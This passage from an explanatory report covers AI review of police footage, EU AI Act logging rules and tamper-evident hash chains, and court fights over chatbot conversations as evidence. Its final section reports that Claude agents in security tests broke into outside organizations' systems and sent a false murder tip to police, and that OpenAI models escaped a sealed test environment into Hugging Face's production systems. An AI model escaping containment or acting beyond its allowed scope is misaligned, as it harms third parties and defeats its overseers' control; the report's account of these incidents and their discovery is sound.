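|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

The scores fell to between 38 and 50 in recordings full of shouting or crowd noise. A tool with that weakness would work worst at protests and in struggles, where police are most likely to use force.

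These percentages are rough. Most of the videos came from news outlets, which favor dramatic incidents, and the researchers ran each system only once. Another AI model checked whether the video supported each event. It agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 events, but only 25 of those were unsupported, too few to measure how often it accepts an unsupported one. Newer models may do better.

Police have used tools that analyze only the audio, but they haven't used the researchers' video system. Mustafa and Husain cite a study of one audio tool that two US departments used routinely, though no one had assessed its accuracy. The researchers recommend that a person check every output against the footage before it enters a record. Checking would take up some of the time saved, but they didn't measure how much.

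Automated review could deter misconduct more effectively by raising the chance that someone notices it. But the police would hold the software's results and logs as well as the footage, and could use the same search to look for evidence against civilians. California's law wouldn't require them to keep or disclose any record of these searches, because it covers AI that writes reports, not AI that only reviews video.

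## The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs

California's law on AI drafts covers one use of AI in one line of work, while the European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs from AI systems that companies and public bodies use for hiring, lending, welfare, policing and other sensitive decisions. The companies that sell and use these systems will keep the logs themselves. Regulators can demand to see the logs, but the Act gives people whom a system turns down only a right to an explanation.

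### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them that July. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law sets fixed dates, replacing the European Commission's plan to link the start to readiness. Systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses must comply from December 2, 2027, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

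The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national enforcement arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The standards may still arrive only shortly before the new deadline. The European standards body CEN plans to publish its logging standard, now in draft as *prEN 18229-1* (2026), at the end of May 2027. That standard builds on an international one, which had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). CEN's listing for the European version of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives a date of June 2027. If these dates hold, companies will have about six months with the finished standards before the first deadline.

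The delay also widens an exemption for older systems. If a provider puts a hiring system on the market in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly after the deadline. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Providers revise AI agents often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption, but companies and regulators are likely to disagree about which updates count as significant.

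### Which agents the Act covers

The Act doesn't mention AI agents by name, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. Whether the logging duty applies depends on what the agent is used for. The table shows whether some typical agent tasks fall under the list of high-risk uses in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act.

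| Covered, or very likely | Not covered, or probably not |
|---|---|
| Filtering job applications or evaluating workers | Writing software or answering customers' questions |
| Scoring people's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud |
| Deciding who gets public benefits | Checking eviction records for a private landlord |
| Pricing life or health insurance | Pricing car insurance |
| Grading students or deciding admissions | Planning the user's own vacation |
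| Ranking emergency calls | An AI company's tests before a system goes on sale |

Even in Europe, the logging duties would therefore probably not apply to the rental company's agent that confused two women named Anna Reed. Losing an apartment can hurt as much as losing a job, so the size of the harm doesn't explain this gap. The list also doesn't clearly cover software that drafts police reports.

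A provider can also conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and a regulator can overrule the conclusion. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and a tool that scores job applicants almost certainly profiles them.

Some employers will ask a general-purpose agent to sort résumés instead of buying a hiring product. An employer that does this can legally become the agent's provider and take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. The agent's original developer must then help the employer comply, unless the developer has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and an employer that overlooked it could have to build the logging without the developer's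 help.

### What the log has to contain

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and major modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor the system. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

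For a hiring system, the Act doesn't explicitly require the log to include the résumé, the score, the reason for the score or the person who approved the rejection. Leaving out the reviewer is a serious omission. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, suggests that logs could reveal whether a bank's staff really assess an AI's credit recommendations or approve them automatically. New York's police supervisors show why that check is worth having, but it is possible only if the log records who reviewed each decision and how long they took.

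Article 12 also concerns what the system can record. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and keep the logs the system generates, but these articles don't explicitly require them to leave logging on. The Act is like a police policy that requires body cameras but is less clear about turning them on.

The draft standards add some detail. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explanation by a German engineering association, reports that the international draft calls for logging routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. The draft is most detailed on errors, where it lists error codes, severity and failed operations. These details help when software breaks down, but a system that misreads a résumé and then rejects the applicant as designed may produce no error code to record.

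### Who keeps it and which authorities can see it

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control. They must do so for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs under financial rules instead.

The Act doesn't define control, but it probably depends on whose servers hold the logs. A provider can therefore avoid most of the duty to keep logs by leaving them with its customers. This may be better for privacy, but it means only the company that made a decision has the evidence about it. The provider must still explain to its customers how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

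A regulator can make a reasoned request for any logs the provider controls (Article 21). That article doesn't mention deployers, but the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act have general powers to demand information from both providers and deployers and to inspect their premises. Nothing in the Act lets a company withhold its logs until it has finished its own investigation, as New York's police did when their review board asked for footage. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security.

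Regulators normally have to ask the company for the relevant log entries, whereas Chicago's oversight agency can log in directly and look for itself. Regulators can check the company's answer through an inspection, but only if they already suspect something. Providers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider that notices its hiring system is discriminating could have to report it.

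The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, such as a hiring agent sold by a large AI company. The AI Office can order a company to keep any data the office considers necessary for judging compliance, which could stop the company from deleting logs. The Act describes this power as an addition to ordinary market surveillance powers, so national authorities may not have it.

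National equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, have lost some independence. The original Act let them request documentation from companies directly, but the amended version makes them go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain and share what they need "without undue delay". New York's review board also depends on an intermediary, but its intermediary is the police department it investigates, which has more reason to withhold material than a regulator does.

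### A rejected applicant with one month left

Suppose that Lena Novak applies for a warehouse job on February 1, 2028, and a newly launched screening system rejects her the same day. The system misread the date format in her résumé and counted five years of experience as two. The employer rents the software from a provider that hosts it, and both companies have a copy of the log. On July 1, Novak hears that the job went to a former colleague with less experience and suspects an error.

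The following table shows who could see the log entries about her.

| Party | What it can see | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The copy on its servers | Must keep it under Article 19 |
| Employer | Its own copy | Must keep it under Article 26 |
| Market surveillance authority | Either copy | Article 21 and its general powers |
| Equality body | What it needs for its work | Article 77, through the authority |
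| Novak, under the AI Act | No log, only an explanation | Article 86 |
| Novak, under data protection law | The personal data about her | Article 15 of the GDPR |
| The public | Nothing | |

Article 86 entitles her to obtain from the employer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could be enough if the employer writes, for example, that the system credited her with two years of experience, because she will see the mistake at once. But if the employer writes only that other candidates were a better match, she has no log to check that against. As with a police report, the party whose decision is in question writes the explanation. The article also sets no deadline for the employer's reply.

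The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86. But the article that defines high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, so few people are likely to benefit before then.

Novak can also complain to the market surveillance authority, as anyone can. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the Act doesn't require it to decide her case or show her what it finds. Its staff must protect trade secrets and delete the data they collect once they no longer need it. If she sues, a court may be able to order the employer to disclose the log, depending on national law.

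### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives Novak a stronger right to the record itself. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, which should include her score and the experience the system credited her with. This right already applies, whether or not the system is high-risk. In Europe, Anna Reed could use it against the rental company.

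Under the right of access, Novak can see data about herself but not the entries about other applicants, so she can't find out whether the system misreads everyone who writes dates as she does. In an example from datenschutz notizen, a hiring system's logs show that it has begun rejecting people from one region. A regulator could find such a pattern, but an applicant with only her own entries couldn't. The GDPR also guarantees information about a decision's logic only when the decision is fully automated, but Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even if a manager approved the rejection.

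Novak's most urgent problem is timing. The employer has a month to answer a GDPR request and can extend this by two months in complex cases. If she asks on July 1, the answer is due on August 1, the day the six-month minimum runs out. She should therefore also use Article 18 of the GDPR, which most applicants have probably never heard of. It lets her require a company to keep data she needs for a legal claim.

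### After six months

From August 1, neither company has to keep the log unless a longer period is "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. If harm is irreversible, CEN's draft standard would require the provider to keep its logs longer, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even when the person affected doesn't know about it. But the provider assesses its own system, and it could argue that Novak's loss is reversible because she can apply for other jobs.

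The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, however, forbids companies to keep personal data longer than necessary. datenschutz notizen notes that the six-month rule gives them a clear justification for keeping logs that long. After that they need another reason, and the cautious choice is to delete the logs. The six-month minimum could therefore easily become the normal period. An applicant who first suspects an error in the seventh month would then probably find the logs deleted, like a Chicagoan who complains about an unflagged police video in the fourth month.

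The draft standard defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of how the system functioned for "a competent authority or provider" to verify that it worked as intended. The definition leaves out the people affected by the system. Keeping logs for six months may be long enough for a provider that monitors its system continuously, but it is short for someone who learns of a mistake by accident.

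### Whether an edited log would show it

The Act doesn't explicitly require logs that reveal tampering. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how they work, but this doesn't cover a company that edits its own log. VDE's summary of the international draft mentions access controls, backups and the integrity of logs when a third party receives them, but not proof that nobody has changed an entry. CEN's draft includes a clause on log protection and defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. Neither standard is final, so an explicit requirement is still possible.

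Courts routinely accept ordinary business records and weigh how far to trust them, so Help Net Security overstates the problem when it argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. But a log matters most when its keeper is accused of something, and the keeper then has a motive to change it.

Hash chaining exposes changes to a log and takes little computation. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different one. Each log entry also carries the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here are three entries from Novak's application, with invented four-character fingerprints in place of the usual 64 characters.

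| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads application 5120: 2 years' experience | none | a41c |
| 2 | Scores application 5120: 41 out of 100 | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | Rejects application 5120 | 7e09 | d253 |

The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If the employer later changes "2 years" to "5 years" to hide the misreading, the fingerprint of entry 1 becomes 90bf, but entry 2 still contains the original, a41c. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch.

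The chain can't reveal an event that the software never logged. If the system hadn't recorded how it read the résumé, the score and the rejection would still form a valid chain of two entries. The chain also can't reveal that an entry was false from the start. Someone could also easily shorten the chain by deleting entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 would still match.

An employer that holds the whole chain can also rebuild it. After changing entry 1, it puts that entry's new fingerprint, 90bf, into entry 2. This changes entry 2's fingerprint, which the employer then puts into entry 3. The last fingerprint changes from d253 to, say, f81a. A computer can do this almost instantly, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one.

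To prevent this, the employer would have to send the last fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator, soon after the software creates it. If the regulator received d253 on February 1, a chain that ends in f81a can't be the original. That fingerprint protects every entry before it, so the regulator needs no other part of the log. The employer could still change new entries undetected until it sends the next fingerprint, but sending one every night would have been more than enough in Novak's case, since nobody had a reason to edit the log for five months.

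### Putting logs in outside hands

A Help Net Security article proposes signing each of an agent's actions with a digital key that the agent doesn't hold, chaining the signatures, and storing the receipts where the agent can't reach them. The article's author is building a tool that works this way. The design would stop an agent with broad access to a company's servers from altering the record of its actions, but it wouldn't stop the company from doing so if the company holds the key and the receipts. The article's claim that any such system will satisfy the aim of Article 12 is too strong, especially since a signature doesn't make a log complete.

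The holder of the fingerprints should be independent of both the provider and the deployer. It could be a regulator, a commercial timestamping service, or a public register that anyone can check. Web browsers already rely on such registers to detect fraudulent website certificates. The fingerprints would reveal almost nothing about the applicants, and the holder could later use them to prove that a log had changed.

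A fingerprint can't replace a deleted log, however. If the employer erases Novak's entries in August, the regulator will know only that a log once existed. To protect against deletion, an independent custodian must hold a full copy, preferably encrypted, and open it only on the order of a court or regulator. Judge Scheindlin has similarly come to think that the police shouldn't be the only ones holding police video.

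The AI Act doesn't require either arrangement. The international draft standard would apparently permit a custodian, since VDE reports that a third party may access logs if it has permission and can guarantee their security and eventual deletion. But companies have little reason to volunteer, because doing so would mainly make their own records harder to dispute.

### Cost, trade secrets and personal data

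The Omnibus rests on the argument that the Act burdens companies too heavily. Storing the logs is a small part of that burden. Suppose a hiring agent writes 50 two-kilobyte entries for each application, and an employer receives 100,000 applications a year. Six months of logs would take up about five gigabytes and cost around ten cents a month to store, assuming a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. Logs a hundred times as detailed would cost about ten dollars a month. Designing the logging, controlling access and paying people to read the results cost more. Late standards make the design work more expensive because companies may have to redo it, which is a fair argument for a delay but not for shorter retention.

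Logs can also expose trade secrets, such as the instructions a provider has written for its agent or the weight it gives to each qualification. The Act requires regulators to keep such information confidential. As for what applicants may see, the EU's highest court ruled in a 2025 case about credit scoring that a company invoking trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Novak needs only the line that credits her with two years of experience, not the scoring formula.

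The most serious objection to keeping logs is that they contain personal data. A hiring system's logs describe thousands of rejected applicants and the employees who reviewed them, and a second copy held by a custodian gives thieves another target. Companies could keep logs briefly by default and preserve the entries of anyone who objects to a decision, which would be better than keeping everything for years. Chicago similarly preserves flagged police video, but it relies on the police to place the flags. If rejection letters gave the deletion date and a link for preserving the record, applicants could make that choice themselves.

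A company can also erase text from a hash-chained log without breaking the chain, provided the software makes a fingerprint of each entry's text and chains only the fingerprints. The software should add a random number to each text before fingerprinting it, and erase that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover a deleted entry by guessing its contents and comparing fingerprints.

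## Chatbot conversations as evidence in court

AI companies save chatbot conversations even where no law requires it. In the United States, police and opposing lawyers have begun using these conversations against users, while bereaved families and publishers want them as evidence against the companies. The company usually holds the fullest copy. But a chatbot user, unlike a rejected job applicant, can normally see the record too, so outsiders can also get it from the user.

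### A warrant for the person behind two prompts

In October 2025 Forbes reported the first publicly known federal warrant asking OpenAI for data about a ChatGPT user. Homeland Security agents had been searching since 2019 for the person behind a group of dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. According to heise's *Precedent*, the suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Another produced a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

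The warrant sought the name, address and payment details of whoever had entered those prompts, and the person's other conversations. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, but its contents aren't public. The agents didn't need it, because the suspect had also given the undercover agent details about his life, including seven years spent in Germany and his father's service in Afghanistan. The case shows that police can get this kind of record, but it provides little evidence of how useful the record is.

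In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. The answers were long and distinctive enough to point to a single account, and the agents had good reason to link its owner to the sites. She worries more about broader "reverse" warrants, which ask a company to identify everyone who typed a particular phrase. If police asked for everyone who had looked up the address of a burned house, they might find the arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

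Google has faced similar demands for location data. Police asked it to identify every phone near a crime scene, and these requests grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) recounts that Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

Pfefferkorn argues that police need a warrant for prompts under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that covers data held by online services. Courts already treat what people type into search engines and web forms as the contents of a communication, even though only a computer receives it, and prompts are hard to distinguish from such text. The agent who applied for the OpenAI warrant cited the Act, which suggests that the government agrees, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused a template.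 The FBI also got a warrant for a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

OpenAI requires a warrant before it discloses the content of conversations, whereas xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The difference matters because police can generally get a subpoena without showing a judge probable cause. EFF argues that the Constitution also requires a warrant. It wants companies to notify users before complying, since people can't challenge a demand they don't know about.

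OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024, very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The number is probably rising, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. According to heise, OpenAI disclosed data from 132 accounts in the second half of 2024. TechSpot puts the figure for the second half of 2025 at more than 80 accounts, over four times the total a year earlier, which would make the 2024 figure about 20. The lower figures may count only requests for the text of conversations.

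### Why Heppner's conversations weren't privileged

A warrant lets investigators obtain a document, but legal privilege can still prevent them from reading it. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. When the FBI arrested him that November, agents seized about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. The documents came from his home, not from Anthropic. Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege, and prosecutors agreed not to inspect the documents until the court ruled.

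In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read Heppner's conversations with a chatbot. He believed that no US court had faced the question before. Attorney-client privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, kept confidential, and meant to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's conversations failed at least two of these three requirements.

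Rakoff thought the privilege claim failed on the ground alone that Claude isn't a lawyer. The privilege depends on a relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline for breaking them. He also thought the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic informed users in its privacy policy that it collects their conversations, trains Claude on them and may disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

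Rakoff considered the purpose of the conversations a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but admitted they hadn't told him to. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, whose work the privilege can cover. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but giving a lawyer an unprivileged document doesn't make it privileged.

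The point about Claude not being a lawyer is strong, but the other two are more doubtful. Email companies also store messages and may have to disclose them, yet people don't ordinarily lose attorney-client privilege by emailing their lawyers. Rakoff relied on Claude's answer to the government to show that it doesn't give legal advice. That answer is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted from Claude, which Rakoff had said was what mattered.

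Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him, he had given up the privilege for that information too. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and a threat to the legal help AI can provide. They argue that it would strip the privilege from a defendant who used an AI translator. A defendant who speaks little English and can't afford an interpreter would lose the most.

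Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. Rakoff held that the doctrine's purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but didn't reflect it when he wrote them. TechSpot reports that Heppner was convicted in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other crimes, but we can't tell from the conviction whether the documents made any difference.

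### A contrary ruling in Michigan

Rakoff announced his decision in court on February 10, 2026, and published his reasons a week later. Also on February 10, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) in Michigan protected Sohyon Warner's use of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*. Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Patti refused Gilbarco's demand for all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case.

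His main reason was that Gilbarco had filed its request after the deadline, but he also ruled that the work product doctrine would have protected the material anyway. The federal rule for civil cases covers documents that a party "or its representative" prepares for litigation, so someone without a lawyer can claim this protection for her own work. Gilbarco argued that Warner had given up the protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and that a litigant gives it up only by disclosing work to an opponent or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands.

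The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Sharing a secret with almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, but work product protection is harder to lose, so Patti could have reached the same result even if he had thought of ChatGPT as a person. Warner also represented herself, while Heppner had lawyers but prepared his reports without their direction.

Rakoff and Patti would probably disagree about whether to protect the chatbot conversations of someone who has a lawyer but uses a chatbot on their own to prepare for a civil case. Rakoff rejected an earlier New York decision that had protected a litigant's own preparations without requiring a lawyer to direct them. The text Patti quoted favors protection because it covers the party as well as the party's representative. Neither ruling binds other judges, and Patti's view on AI may carry less weight because he had already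 rejected the request as late.

### The cases that reach the public

A 2026 Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's summary. Several of the examples involved no warrant to an AI company. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars agreed to let police search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him, and he later pleaded guilty. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent to such searches, although they can usually refuse.

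In civil cases, lawyers can request chatbot conversations during discovery. A teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms contributed to social media addiction. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked the chatbot to explain his father's remark about a million-dollar settlement. He dropped the case against Meta and settled with the other three companies. One of his lawyers said that the messages hadn't affected the outcome, but that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist.

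The Post's review also covers a Michigan tire salesman whose former employer accused him of taking customers to a rival. He had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could retrieve deleted emails, including through a court subpoena. The employer argued that this showed he had tried to hide evidence, and a judge ordered him to pay attorneys' fees.

OpenAI can also start a case by reporting a user. It contacted the FBI about a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Police charged him with stalking and making threats, and he pleaded guilty. OpenAI uses software to find conversations about dangerous behavior, and its staff may alert the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. The company hasn't disclosed how often it alerts the police.

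These examples are a selected sample because warrants often stay sealed, and many investigations and lawsuits end before anyone files the evidence in open court. Journalists are also more likely to notice a conversation with a startling line. Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* describes one from a Florida murder case, in which prosecutors allege that the defendant asked ChatGPT about putting a person in a garbage bag and a dumpster.

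Conversations that help a suspect are especially likely to go uncounted. If a chat supports someone's alibi and the police drop the case, the chat won't appear in any court record. The Post's count therefore can't show whether conversations hurt suspects more often than they help them, just as counts of prosecutions couldn't show this for police footage.

### Families who want to know what the chatbot told a relative

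Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August, accusing the chatbot of coaching him. OpenAI responded in November that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT hadn't caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

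Both sides could be quoting the conversations accurately. The chatbot could have suggested seeking help a hundred times and still given dangerous replies elsewhere in a long history. Even those replies wouldn't prove that it caused the death. A court would need to read the exchanges in order, especially the last ones. OpenAI said it had submitted the transcripts under seal, which protects the family's privacy but prevents outsiders from checking either account. The parents can check OpenAI's account because they have their own copy.

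The family of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, was in a weaker position. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. Soelberg had posted videos of some of his conversations online, but the estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full history, including conversations from the days before the killing. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the lawsuit, but did not publicly answer that allegation.

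A company has a legitimate reason to be careful with a dead user's conversations, which may contain other people's secrets. Adams's estate also represents the victim, not the account holder. But once the case is in court, a judge can limit who reads the conversations. OpenAI's argument in the Raine case also makes a refusal harder to defend. If only a full reading can show whether ChatGPT contributed to a death, the Adams family needs the full history too.

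### Twenty million strangers' conversations

The largest disclosure involves the conversations of people who aren't parties to the lawsuit. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, partly because they say ChatGPT reproduces their articles. The other publishers include the Daily News papers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis, according to OpenAI's (2025) first objection to the disclosure. In May 2024 the publishers asked for ChatGPT logs related to their content. They proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and agreed to 20 million. In October 2025 they demanded all 20 million, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand them over after removing identifying details.

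OpenAI's best argument was that few of the conversations concerned the publishers' work. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent did, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to find those with search terms and text matching. It proposed that the parties use software to classify the rest without reading them.

Removing names also leaves much private information in the conversations. In an updated objection that December, OpenAI (2025) explained that the process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but isn't designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone. A conversation about someone's finances, immigration status or unpublished journalism would stay readable. The users weren't part of the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI also complained that the same court had refused to make the Times hand over logs of its own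 use of OpenAI's models, which contained similarly sensitive material.

OpenAI's privacy argument serves its own interests, since the logs could help its opponents, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Wang called the users' privacy concerns sincere but concluded that the whole sample was relevant. Conversations containing copied articles could support the publishers' claims, and the rest could support OpenAI's defenses. This conclusion is reasonable because nobody can judge how rare copying is from the copied passages alone. OpenAI's plan would also have made the publishers rely on automated labels for nearly all of the sample. Still, the court could have tried that plan first and ordered wider access if it failed.

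In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decisions as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Under that lenient standard, he didn't have to decide whether he would have ordered the same. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the privacy safeguards he relied on. The sample of 20 million logs was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would remove identifying details from it, and a protective order would restrict who could see what remained.

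OpenAI had cited a 2010 appeals court decision that protected people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped. Stein thought ChatGPT users were different because they had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. In *Heppner* a month later, Rakoff took Stein's order to mean that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in their chatbot conversations. If other judges extend that view to criminal searches, the government could argue that the Constitution doesn't require a warrant for prompts. Users would then depend on the Stored Communications Act and company policy for protection.

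The publishers' side, its experts and a group of authors suing OpenAI in the same proceedings may read the conversations, but the public can't. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* notes that the protective order limits who else can see them.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it began filtering out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered". The publishers had been asking for logs for almost two years. Like New York's review board, they had to rely on the record holder to find out what records existed.

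The lawsuit also took away some of users' control over deletion. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT outputs, even though some users would want to delete theirs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein let the order stand, accepting as a "permissible inference" that some of those users might be infringing copyrights. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Users who deleted conversations that summer had no individual say in whether OpenAI kept them.

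### How the routes compare

Nobody publishes success rates for getting hold of chatbot conversations. The costs and speeds in the table are rough judgments based on the cases above and on how these procedures usually work.

| Who wants the conversation | Route | Cost and speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Search the user's phone with consent | Almost free and immediate | The user can refuse |
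| Police | Serve a warrant on the AI company | Mostly staff time, usually faster than a lawsuit | Showing a judge probable cause |
| The user's opponent in a lawsuit | Request it from the user in discovery | Lawyers' fees, often months | Relevance, deadlines or work product protection |
| The company's opponent in a lawsuit | Request it from the company in discovery | Very expensive, potentially years | Privacy objections and the volume of data |
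| A bereaved family | Open the relative's phone or account | Almost free if they can unlock it | A missing password or deleted chats |
| A bereaved family | Ask the company, then sue | Quick if it agrees, otherwise slow and expensive | The company's refusal |
| The user | Open or download the history | Free and quick | Deletion or a lost account |

Police have the easiest access. Many people hand over their phones, and OpenAI and xAI produced data in response to the known warrants. But rejected warrant applications would rarely become public, so the known warrants aren't evidence that police usually succeed.

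The publishers also succeeded, but Stein's ruling came about 20 months after their first request. They had experienced lawyers and claims valuable enough to justify the cost. A family seeking one person's conversations is asking for far less data, but it may have to find a lawyer and bring a case before it knows what they contain. The Raines avoided this problem because they could read the conversations on their son's phone.

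OpenAI's storage system adds another obstacle. OpenAI told the court that it compresses older conversations and can't search their text without first unpacking it. That makes it harder to look for everyone who discussed a certain subject, which gives users some protection against the broad warrants Pfefferkorn fears. The protection is weaker when someone can name the account, and OpenAI could remove it by changing how it stores the data.

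Users can read their own conversations most easily, but they have little power to stop others from reading them. They can refuse a phone search and delete old chats, though deleting chats once a lawsuit is likely can bring penalties. Someone preparing for a criminal case should ask a lawyer before consulting a chatbot, because Rakoff left open the possibility that the privilege would cover conversations held at a lawyer's direction.

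## Anthropic's searches of its own agents' transcripts in 2026

People who want an AI company's chatbot conversations usually have to request them, often through a court. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records without such a request and found that Claude, working as an agent in security tests, had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic later searched millions more transcripts, found a fourth break-in and corrected parts of its first account. Nearly everything the public knows about these break-ins comes from Anthropic.

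| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest known break-in, which Anthropic finds in August |
| April | The earliest of the three break-ins it reports in July |
| July 18 | Claude sends a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses a break-in by its own models |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing its transcripts |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
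| September 9 | It reports the fourth and a much wider search |
| October 7 | It informs the Philadelphia police about the tip |
| October 9 | It reports other unintended actions on real websites |

### What prompted the first search

OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to begin checking two days later whether Claude had done anything similar, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. On July 27, it contacted the affected organizations and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. Neither of the two affected organizations it reached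 had noticed anything.

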